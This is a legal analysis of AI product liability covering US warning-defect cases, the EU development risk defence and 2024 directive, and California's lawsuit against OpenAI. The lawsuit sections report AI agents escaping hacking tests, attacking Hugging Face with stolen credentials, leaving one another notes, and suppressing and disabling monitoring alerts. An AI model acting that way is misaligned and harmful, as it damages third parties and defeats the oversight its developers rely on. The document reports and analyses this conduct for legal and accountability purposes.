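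The court also found that the trial judge had wrongly focused on what Lederle knew in 1960, when Feldman first took the drug. By November 1962 Lederle clearly knew of the danger, yet it sold Declomycin without a warning for another year. The court ordered a new trial and said that Lederle would be responsible at least for any worsening of the stains in that period. A jury later found for Feldman, and this time Lederle appealed, according to a 1989 ruling in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*.

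The ruling is weakest in its treatment of the asbestos case, *Beshada*. The court limited *Beshada* to its own facts instead of overruling it, and never fully explained why a worker should recover damages for an undiscoverable danger when a child taking an antibiotic should not. It suggested that the asbestos makers might have had access to other warning signs, although in 1982 it had assumed that they could not have known of the danger. A 2020 ruling published by New Jersey Courts still described *Beshada* as allowing liability for undiscoverable dangers.

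Others objected that the court had brought negligence back under another name. The court accepted that negligence and strict liability may be "functional equivalents" in warning cases. The main difference left between them in New Jersey was the burden of proof.

### Where American law settled

The Supreme Court of California considered the same question in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The plaintiffs alleged that DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, had injured them in the womb. The court held that a drug maker is liable for failing to warn of a danger only if it knew or should have known of it. According to Pink Sheet, a drug industry publication, the court thought strict liability would make drugs more expensive and discourage research.

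Three years later, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) extended this approach to other products. Carl Anderson, an electrician, said he had developed lung disease after working near asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard between 1941 and 1976. The court allowed the makers to present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger, reasoning that no one can warn of something "unknowable".

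Justice Stanley Mosk, who had written the DES opinion, objected that the opinion made a narrow exception for medicines, which can save lives. He also thought that once liability depends on what the maker knew or should have known, strict liability often differs little from negligence in practice.

The majority gave an example of how strict liability differs from negligence. If other scientists had found a danger but a company's own tests showed none, the company might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape a negligence claim. Under California's strict liability rule, it would still have to pay, because the test is the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time. Whether an AI model is a product is disputed, but if a court treated it as one, a developer could not rely on its own tests finding no fault when the field had already recognised it.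 A single new paper might not be enough to show that the field had done so.

Massachusetts followed New Jersey in adopting hindsight liability and then in abandoning it, which it did in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The court wrote that the law's goal is "to induce conduct that is capable of being performed". It counted only four states that still judged warnings by hindsight: Massachusetts, Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington. Baxter still lost, because the jury had also found it negligent.

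The Massachusetts court relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements are not binding, but courts often adopt their rules. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm" and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

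These rulings concern warnings, but an injured person may be able to sue over the product's design instead. In California, one test of a design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Justice Allen Broussard pointed out in *Anderson* that what the maker could have known may be irrelevant to that test, though the majority left the question open.

### The duty to test

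A company cannot claim that a danger was unknowable just because it did not look for it. A comment on section 2(c), which the court quoted in *Vassallo*, requires reasonable testing before sale and adds, "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal."

Courts also hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, a stricter standard than the knowledge of an average company. In *Feldman*, the court expected manufacturers to follow scientific developments and, at least where public health is at stake, to seek out information about how people use their products. A substantial number of complaints from doctors or consumers can also give a manufacturer enough knowledge to require a warning.

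The implant maker in the Massachusetts case, Heyer-Schulte, fell well short of this. In 1976 it received 129 complaints of ruptured implants. A new silicone gel passed its seven-day and thirty-day toxicity tests but failed the ninety-day test. The company kept using the gel, and the court found no sign that it repeated the ninety-day test. It ran few animal studies and no clinical ones. Its president rejected a proposed warning that escaped gel might have "untoward consequences".

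Poor testing is evidence that a product or its warning was defective, not a separate ground for liability. An earlier Massachusetts case treated it as irrelevant unless a better test would have produced useful information. This could be a serious obstacle for someone harmed by an AI model. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes passed eight standard questions, so a plaintiff would have to show that a careful developer would also have asked it about fishing. That seems arguable, given the training data.

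One part of this inquiry is much easier for AI than it was for asbestos. Nobody can rerun the medical research of 1940, but if a developer has kept the exact model it sold, an expert can test it years later with the methods available at its release. The court would still have to decide which of those methods a reasonable developer would have used, but it would not have to guess at the results. This weakens the argument that trials about past knowledge are too speculative, and it is another good reason to require developers to preserve old models.

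### The duty to warn after sale

The New Jersey and Massachusetts courts both held that a maker's duty to warn can continue when it learns of a danger after the sale. Under *Feldman*, Lederle would have had to alert doctors who already had Declomycin in stock, including the patient's father. In *Vassallo*, the court required makers to warn at least the product's buyers.

Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* sets four conditions for this duty, and all of them must be met. They are easier to satisfy for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers than for an open-weight model:

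| Condition | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk | Its logs may reveal the fault | It depends largely on reports from others |
| It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk | It can contact account holders | It may not know who has a copy |
| It can reach them, and they can act on the warning | It can show a notice before the next conversation | It can publish a notice that some users will miss |
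| The risk justifies the burden of warning | A notice costs little | A notice costs little but may achieve less |

According to the Restatement's commentary, the words "reasonably should know" generally do not require sellers to monitor their products constantly, because that is usually too burdensome. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices are an exception, as they have traditionally had a continuing duty to test and monitor. Other sellers may have to investigate when they have good reason to suspect a new danger.

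A court would therefore have to decide whether an AI developer is more like a drug maker or an ordinary manufacturer. The argument from burden is fairly weak for a company that already stores and searches its users' conversations, but stronger for one that has promised not to store them.

### Whether it pays a company to look

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines how liability affects a company's decision to investigate its own risks. In the model, strict liability gives the right incentive because the company pays both for the research and for any harm the research could have prevented. Under a negligence rule, the incentive depends on whether courts consider what the company should have found out.

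Suppose a developer can run a test for $1 million before releasing a model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a certain defect, and the test will reveal it if it is there. The defect would cause $50 million of harm, and a warning would halve this. The company's expected costs under three rules are:

| What the company is liable for | If it does not test | If it tests and warns of any defect |
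|---|---|---|
| Only dangers it actually knew about | $0 | $1 million |
| Dangers it knew or should have known about | $5 million (10% of $50 million) | $1 million |
| All harm from the defect, judged in hindsight | $5 million | $3.5 million ($1 million plus 10% of $25 million) |

A company that is liable only for what it knows saves $1 million by not testing. Under either of the other rules, testing is cheaper for the company. Testing is also better for society because it cuts the total expected cost of testing and harm from $5 million to $3.5 million.

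The example makes several assumptions:

- The warning is free, and the company cares only about its average costs.
- The company can pay any damages in full, and everyone it harms can prove their case.
- Under the should-have-known rule, the court considers the test reasonable, charges an untested company for the full $50 million, and excuses a company that tested and warned.
- Under hindsight liability, the company pays for the remaining harm even after a warning. This is broader than *Beshada*, which concerned companies that had given no warning.

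If a court charged the company only for the $25 million in harm that a warning would have prevented, skipping the test would cost it $2.5 million on average, and it would still test. But if the company had only $8 million to lose, skipping the test would cost it at most $800,000 on average, and it would not test under any of the rules. Liability alone therefore works poorly for a small developer whose model could cause enormous harm.

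The should-have-known rule also depends on the court's ability to judge tests. A company could run a token test that costs $100,000 and never finds the defect. If the court cannot tell it from the real test, the company will choose it and save $900,000. Under hindsight liability, the company would choose the real test even if the court knew nothing about testing, because its expected cost would be $3.5 million with the real test and $5.1 million with the token test.

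This worry is realistic for AI, because a judge would have to understand why GPT-4 Turbo solved 8 of 300 coding problems in one setup and 54 in another before deciding whether a developer had tried hard enough. Making the developer prove that its testing was adequate, as in *Feldman*, should help, because a confused court would then rule against the developer.

Courts can also make the opposite mistake, because once a failure is known, almost any test that would have caught it can look obvious. If the real test cost $3 million, running it would raise the total expected cost from $5 million to $5.5 million, so a sensible company would not run it. But a company that expected the court to demand the test would spend the $3 million to avoid a $5 million liability. Under hindsight liability, it would compare $5 million without the test to $5.5 million with it, and correctly skip the test.

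Companies also have to decide whether to keep studying a product after selling it. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998) considers whether courts should use risk information that emerges after a sale. If they do, a company's later research may prevent future injuries but also create evidence for lawsuits over past ones. A firm duty to monitor and warn after sale could partly offset this reason to stop the research.

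### The dispute over hindsight liability

The example concerns a defect that a test could find. If no test could have found the defect, hindsight liability cannot improve the decision about whether to test for it, and the dispute is mainly about who should bear the loss. Hindsight liability may still encourage research that makes similar dangers discoverable later, which is why the court in *Beshada* refused to treat the state of science as outside the industry's control.

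The most practical objection to liability for unknowable dangers concerns insurance. In a footnote in *Anderson*, the California court wrote that spreading the losses from such dangers is "generally regarded as not feasible", and quoted the legal scholar John Wade, who asked how anyone could calculate the premiums. The New Jersey court had answered that strict liability already covered defects the maker did not know about, and that the companies had not explained why spreading the losses would work any worse when nobody could have known. This answer is good when undiscovered faults cause a fairly steady number of injuries across many products, but less convincing for a widely used AI model, where one fault could injure people in thousands of places and produce all the claims at once.

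Companies may also keep useful products off the market. In the DES case, the California court feared that drug makers would hesitate to develop better products if later science could increase their liability. It is better that nobody sells a model if its undiscovered faults do more harm than the model does good. But a company counts its own profits, not all the benefits to patients or users, so it may abandon a product whose benefits outweigh its harms.

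Critics understandably call such liability unfair, since the company did nothing that anyone at the time would have called wrong. The court in *Beshada* replied that, without blaming the companies or asking them to do the impossible, it was choosing between two parties ignorant of the danger, one of whom had profited from the product while the other had become ill. That is a strong reason to compensate the injured person, but a public fund or compulsory insurance could also do so without a finding that the company had failed to warn.

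Hindsight liability does little to improve disclosure of unknown dangers. The California court observed in *Anderson* that if any warning were enough to avoid liability, makers could escape it with warnings too broad to be useful. A hindsight rule would therefore have to disregard statements such as "this model may cause unexpected harm", but the developer could say nothing more specific until somebody had found the fault. The should-have-known rule gives the developer a clearer task, which is to test, report what it finds and keep the evidence. The rule's success depends on courts demanding that evidence, so the best feature of the American rulings here is New Jersey's decision to put the burden of proof on the maker. The European Union's development risk defence also puts that burden on the producer.

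## The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European product liability law starts closer to New Jersey's asbestos ruling than to the rule most American states now follow. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes a producer pay for harm caused by its defective product, however careful the producer was. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

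Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

European governments began discussing the directive around 1970 because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The defence might have protected a company in the position of thalidomide's maker, so some countries understandably disliked it. The directive let each country drop the defence, on the grounds that some might find it too restrictive of consumers' rights. Finland and Luxembourg dropped it.

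### Whose knowledge counts

The leading ruling on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's own wording of the defence referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could defend itself by citing its industry's usual precautions.

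The court largely accepted the Commission's reading of the directive. The defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge in any field, not industry practice, and the law presumes that the producer has that knowledge. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Commission still lost, because no British court had yet misapplied the wording and the British Act required judges to follow the directive.

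The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated both parts of this test. A single scientist's warning is enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if everyone else disagrees. But a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal would not count against a European manufacturer. The test is much stricter than California's test of generally recognised knowledge. After Betley's team published its results on insecure code in 2025, a developer in Europe could not have defended itself by arguing that the rest of the field was still unconvinced.

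In AI, secrecy is a more realistic obstacle to access. An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, later suggested that the true equivalent of Manchuria might be unpublished research inside one company's laboratory. If so, when a developer finds a new kind of failure and tells nobody, its competitors could still use the defence. The developer itself would probably lose the defence, because finding the defect shows that it was discoverable.

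### The infected blood case

Burton made this suggestion in the High Court case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. About 1% of blood carried the virus. Doctors knew of the danger but rarely told patients. For most of the period nobody could prevent these infections, at first because scientists had not identified the virus and then because they had no test for it. Britain began screening blood in September 1991.

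The blood authority argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions. It also relied on the development risk defence, because it could not have discovered which bags were infected.

Burton rejected both arguments. Patients were entitled to expect clean blood, not "a form of Russian roulette", and it was irrelevant whether the authority could have prevented the infections. The defence covers only dangers that nobody could have known about. Once a danger is known, a producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which units are affected. This was harsh on a public service that had to supply blood, but the alternative was to leave the patients uncompensated. The government decided not to appeal, partly to spare the claimants more uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) put the compensation at over £6 million.

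European courts have not all applied the defence the same way. Burton's judgment, reprinted in part in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, discusses a 1999 Amsterdam case in which a patient caught HIV from screened blood. The donor had been infected too recently for any test to show it, and the blood service estimated the risk at one in a million. The Dutch court found the blood defective but accepted the defence. Germany's highest civil court refused the defence to the producer of a mineral water bottle that exploded, even though the damage may have been impossible to detect. Burton's ruling never bound courts in other countries, though it may persuade them.

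### Whether "unforeseen behaviour" is a known risk

Everyone in the industry knows that AI models sometimes behave in unforeseen ways. A claimant could argue that every failure is therefore a known risk, and that the developer, like the blood authority, merely cannot tell which conversation will go wrong.

This argument is probably too broad. The blood authority knew what the disease was, how it reached patients and roughly how often. "Unforeseen behaviour" does not identify any particular harm, and any new medicine could also have unforeseen effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no producer could ever use it.

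Claimants have a better argument when they describe the failure more specifically:

| Failure | What researchers knew at the time | Is the defence likely to work? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | Language models sometimes state falsehoods, though nobody can predict which answers will be false | No |
| In 2024, a model trained on insecure code tells a user to do something dangerous | Nobody had reported that such training could have this effect | Possibly |
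| The same failure in late 2026 | Several published studies described the effect | No |
| In 2025, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaves only when the subject is the sea | Narrow training could cause broad misbehaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues had not yet published their results on fish recipes | It depends on how specifically the court defines the defect |

A defect can also be discoverable even if nobody has discovered it. A claimant could argue that if a user triggered a fault by typing a sentence, a tester could have typed the same sentence before release. If courts accepted this argument, AI developers would have almost no defence. A court would more likely treat a fault as discoverable only if existing knowledge gave testers a method for finding it, or at least a reason to look in that area. The EU's code of practice would be useful evidence of which methods existed.

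Another open question is whether the expense of finding a defect matters. Millions of automated tests might reveal a fault too rare for ordinary testing to find. American courts require only reasonable testing, but the wording of the European defence does not excuse developers from a search because it would have been expensive.

Burton accepted that a product may not be defective if the public fully understands and accepts a risk, which would require publicity and probably an explicit warning. A notice that a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong could therefore help the developer argue that its product meets people's expectations. But the notice would also prove that the risk was known, so the developer would lose the development risk defence. A notice that the chatbot "may behave unexpectedly" is too vague to help much with that argument or to prove much about which risks were known.

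### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It settles an old dispute by defining software as a product. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

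Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is initially outside the new directive. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under it. Developers update hosted models so often that the old rules may not protect them for long.

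Under Article 7, courts still ask whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, but they must now consider additional circumstances. One is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Another is when the product left the maker's control. If the maker keeps control after sales begin, courts consider the safety people could expect when that control ended, rather than when sales began. The release of a better model does not by itself make the old one defective.

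Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form. However, the maker has to disclose only evidence that exists, so a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over.

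Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires the court to presume that a product is defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely

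The court must also presume causation when the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, or when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 11 keeps the development risk defence, but the maker must now prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore has control for the model's entire commercial life, while the developer of an open-weight model may have little control over downloaded copies. Makers also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

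Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* notes that nobody yet knows how the presumption for complex products will interact with the defence. A developer that argues its model was too complicated for anyone to have found the defect also gives the claimant a reason to invoke the presumption, because the same complexity makes the defect hard to prove.

### Which countries keep the defence

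The new directive mostly forbids countries to depart from its rules, but Article 18 makes an exception for this defence. Countries that already exclude it may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Others may remove it only for specific categories of product, and must show that removing it is proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore try to remove the defence for AI alone, after giving the Commission up to six months to comment.

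In June 2026, the legal blog Inside Privacy listed nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Germany's 2025 draft excluded genetic engineering from the defence, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Finland's draft law continues to reject the defence altogether, and Luxembourg rejected it under the old directive.

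Germany's parliament adopted its new law in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The delay matters to injured people because a directive generally cannot create duties for a private company until national law does. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows.

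The differences could also influence where people sue. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns of forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country with the most favourable rules.

### A fault discovered a year after release

Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in Germany on 1 March 2027. On 1 March 2028, a researcher reports that the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller to people who mention that they are fasting. One user had already suffered liver damage in August 2027. A second user suffers liver damage in May 2028 because the company has not fixed the fault.

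Each user would take much the same steps:

1. Show a type of damage that the directive covers, in this case personal injury.
2. Give the court enough to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation, medical records and the researcher's report.
3. Ask for the company's test results, complaints, logs and records of which version was running.
4. Prove that the chatbot was defective, or rely on a presumption if the company withholds evidence or the technical difficulties are excessive.
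5. Connect the advice to the injury. If liver damage is typical of such an overdose, the court will presume the connection once the defect is established.

The company might first reply that bad advice is not a defective product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The users could answer that the 2024 directive expressly covers software, and that their complaint is about how the software works. The users' argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the point.

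The company would then raise the development risk defence, which should fail against the second user because the fault was public two months before the injury and the company still controlled the chatbot. The company might argue that the word "or" in Article 11 lets it choose the release date instead, but that reading would make the reference to its period of control pointless.

The first user's case is harder to decide. Read literally, the period of control includes March 2028, so a discovery made seven months after the injury could defeat the defence. But the defence exists to prevent liability based on hindsight, so a court would probably consider only what was discoverable by August 2027.

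The result would then depend on how the researcher found the fault. If she used a standard method from 2026, the company could have used it too, but if she had to invent a method, the defence might succeed. The company has the burden of proof, so it needs records of its own search and a saved copy of the model on which experts can try the methods of 2027. A company that avoided testing would have no test results to disclose, but it would also have little evidence for its defence.

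Users have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after release, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses:

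| Example | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Advice from a chatbot causes physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| An AI agent wipes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| An agent damages a home computer that its owner also uses for work | Yes |
| An agent loses a customer's savings on bad trades | No |
| An agent destroys a company's files | No |

The gap for financial losses matters because companies increasingly sell agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if it bought the model from someone else, but it is strictly liable only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. Customers would have to recover other losses under their contract or national law.

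### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on a company's fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the company's fault had led to the harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

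The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. In an October debate in the European Parliament, the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new liability act that also covers testing and development. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger an innovation, and that its maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had taken a similar position on autonomous agents earlier that month.

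The AI Act does little to compensate victims, since its fines do not go to them. The new product liability rules let victims claim compensation, but they would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and because most of the agents' activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never put on the market. Hugging Face would instead have to prove fault under national law.

Bringing back the 2022 proposal might not have changed that. It would still have required fault, and its rules on evidence concerned high-risk systems, a legal category that may not include a research prototype in a hacking test. Van Sparrentak's idea would fill more of the gap, and so might the liability framework that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

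## California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026 under two laws much older than AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers harm, such as river pollution, to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither law requires the state to show that OpenAI broke SB 53.

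### The claims and the remedies

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta makes the allegations on "information and belief", meaning that the state has reason to believe them but may lack first-hand knowledge. The main ones are that OpenAI:

- knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring
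- deliberately removed protections from its models while training and testing them
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped
- misled customers and the public about how safely it ran its tests
- obstructed the state's investigation

The investigation became formal in September, and Bonta served a subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

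The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
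|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| An action by the agents that attacked Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| One Californian reading a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |

The figure of one million readers is hypothetical, and a court can set a lower amount per violation. But courts do count misleading statements this way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per communication. Such penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need restitution or a lawsuit of its own to be compensated.

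The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. In a newsletter on 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta accused the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety".

### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The argument is that OpenAI could foresee the general kind of harm, even though it could not know exactly how unpredictable models would cause it.

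Negligence law largely accepts that distinction. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a phone booth, who said the door had jammed when he tried to get out. A car had already hit another booth at the same spot. The California Supreme Court let the case against the phone company and others proceed, holding that the general character of the event must be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens.

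By this reasoning, OpenAI only had to foresee that models given hacking tasks, with their safeguards reduced, might hack something outside the test. It did not have to foresee that agents would leave one another notes on a shared server or attack Hugging Face to find a test's answers. The state can fairly easily argue that the general risk was foreseeable.

The argument gets weaker as the kind of harm gets vaguer. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour and caught fire. The ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire damage because it could not have foreseen that the oil would burn, although it could have foreseen that the oil would foul the nearby slipways. American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could have foreseen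 that the model would write bad code, but probably not that it would tell people to electrocute themselves, even though people knew that language models were unpredictable.

Bonta's case is therefore stronger when it rests on what OpenAI knew about its models' hacking and deception than when it rests on unpredictability alone. If unpredictability were enough to make a harm foreseeable, every harm a model caused would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

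Foreseeability also does not prove negligence. A company must take reasonable precautions. One common test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that agents will escape a test and do $20 million of damage. If better isolation would halve that chance, it would prevent $200,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying for $100,000. The company needs a rough idea of how often agents escape, but it doesn't need to know which route they will take. Even if it cannot predict what a model will do, it can cut the network connection or watch the test more closely.

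OpenAI's best answer is that it took precautions. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. A jury might excuse a company for failing to anticipate a new flaw, but it would be less likely to excuse OpenAI for resuming hacking tests two days after finding that an intruder had taken control of one of its own servers.

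### What public nuisance law adds

Bonta has not brought a negligence claim, and nuisance has different rules. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes, but required proof that they actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That may be why Bonta writes that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The state in the paint case did not have to prove that the companies knew which houses would become dangerous, so by analogy Bonta should not have to prove that OpenAI knew which website its agents would attack.

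OpenAI can object that a break-in at one company is not a public nuisance. The state answers that the danger extends to any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. It also cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents on websites and foreign government databases.

OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem, leaving no danger for a court to remove. Bonta points to a later disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, which is good evidence that some danger remained after the repairs.

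A broader objection is that nuisance law was never meant to regulate how companies develop technology. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's courts have been more willing to use nuisance law against companies, as the paint case shows, but a developer can tell little from that law in advance about how much isolation or monitoring is enough.

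### Whether OpenAI's assurances misled the public

The deception claim depends less on what anyone could foresee. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly and falsely promised robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to hold its models. For example, the complaint alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

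Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive or that any customer relied on the statement. Honest ignorance is therefore a weaker defence here than under SB 53, whose ban on false statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law can cover statements about how a company works as well as claims about what it sells. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than political speech. An assurance about how OpenAI runs its tests seems similar, since customers may prefer a developer they consider careful.

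Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. Courts usually treat a vague boast as sales talk. "Robust" may be too vague to be false, but "continuous" is easier to check against records. OpenAI could also argue that its framework described a goal, or that its monitoring worked to some extent, since the monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the breach.

The two claims make ignorance an awkward defense for OpenAI. If its staff understood the early signs and carried on, that supports the allegation that it knowingly ran a dangerous test. If they missed the signs, that suggests its monitoring was worse than the public had been led to believe. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face contacted it. That account helps OpenAI against the first claim but hurts it against the second.

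OpenAI also cannot rely much on the state's earlier view that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The California Supreme Court said in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a law protects a company from an unfair competition claim only if it permits the company's conduct, not if it merely fails to ban it. Although SB 53 did not require a report on the breach, nothing in it permitted misleading the public about testing.

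If Bonta wins, developers will have another reason to keep their promises vague. A better response would be to make narrower promises that a court or a customer could check, such as "an automated monitor reads what agents do during hacking tests, and staff on call decide whether to stop the test, but we do not yet monitor all training".

### More than 80 incidents, and 27 disclosed

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of them.

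The two counts may not cover the same thing. One published case could include several losses of control, and an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might appear in one list but not the other. OpenAI was also still publishing cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported a batch in September along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The published total had reached 19 by mid-October.

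The larger number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean the company was unusually good at noticing small failures. Severity matters too, because one attack on a hospital would outweigh many harmless visits to a public website. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Without that information, his office cannot determine how often the tests led to a loss of control or how severe the incidents were.

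Keeping an incident private is not necessarily illegal, since SB 53 requires reports on only a narrow class of incidents. But if OpenAI let readers believe that its published cases were the full list, the missing ones would support the deception claim. The omissions would be much less damaging if it had written "we are publishing 27 of more than 80 incidents and are still reviewing the rest".

### OpenAI's answer that every laboratory has this problem

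In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents.

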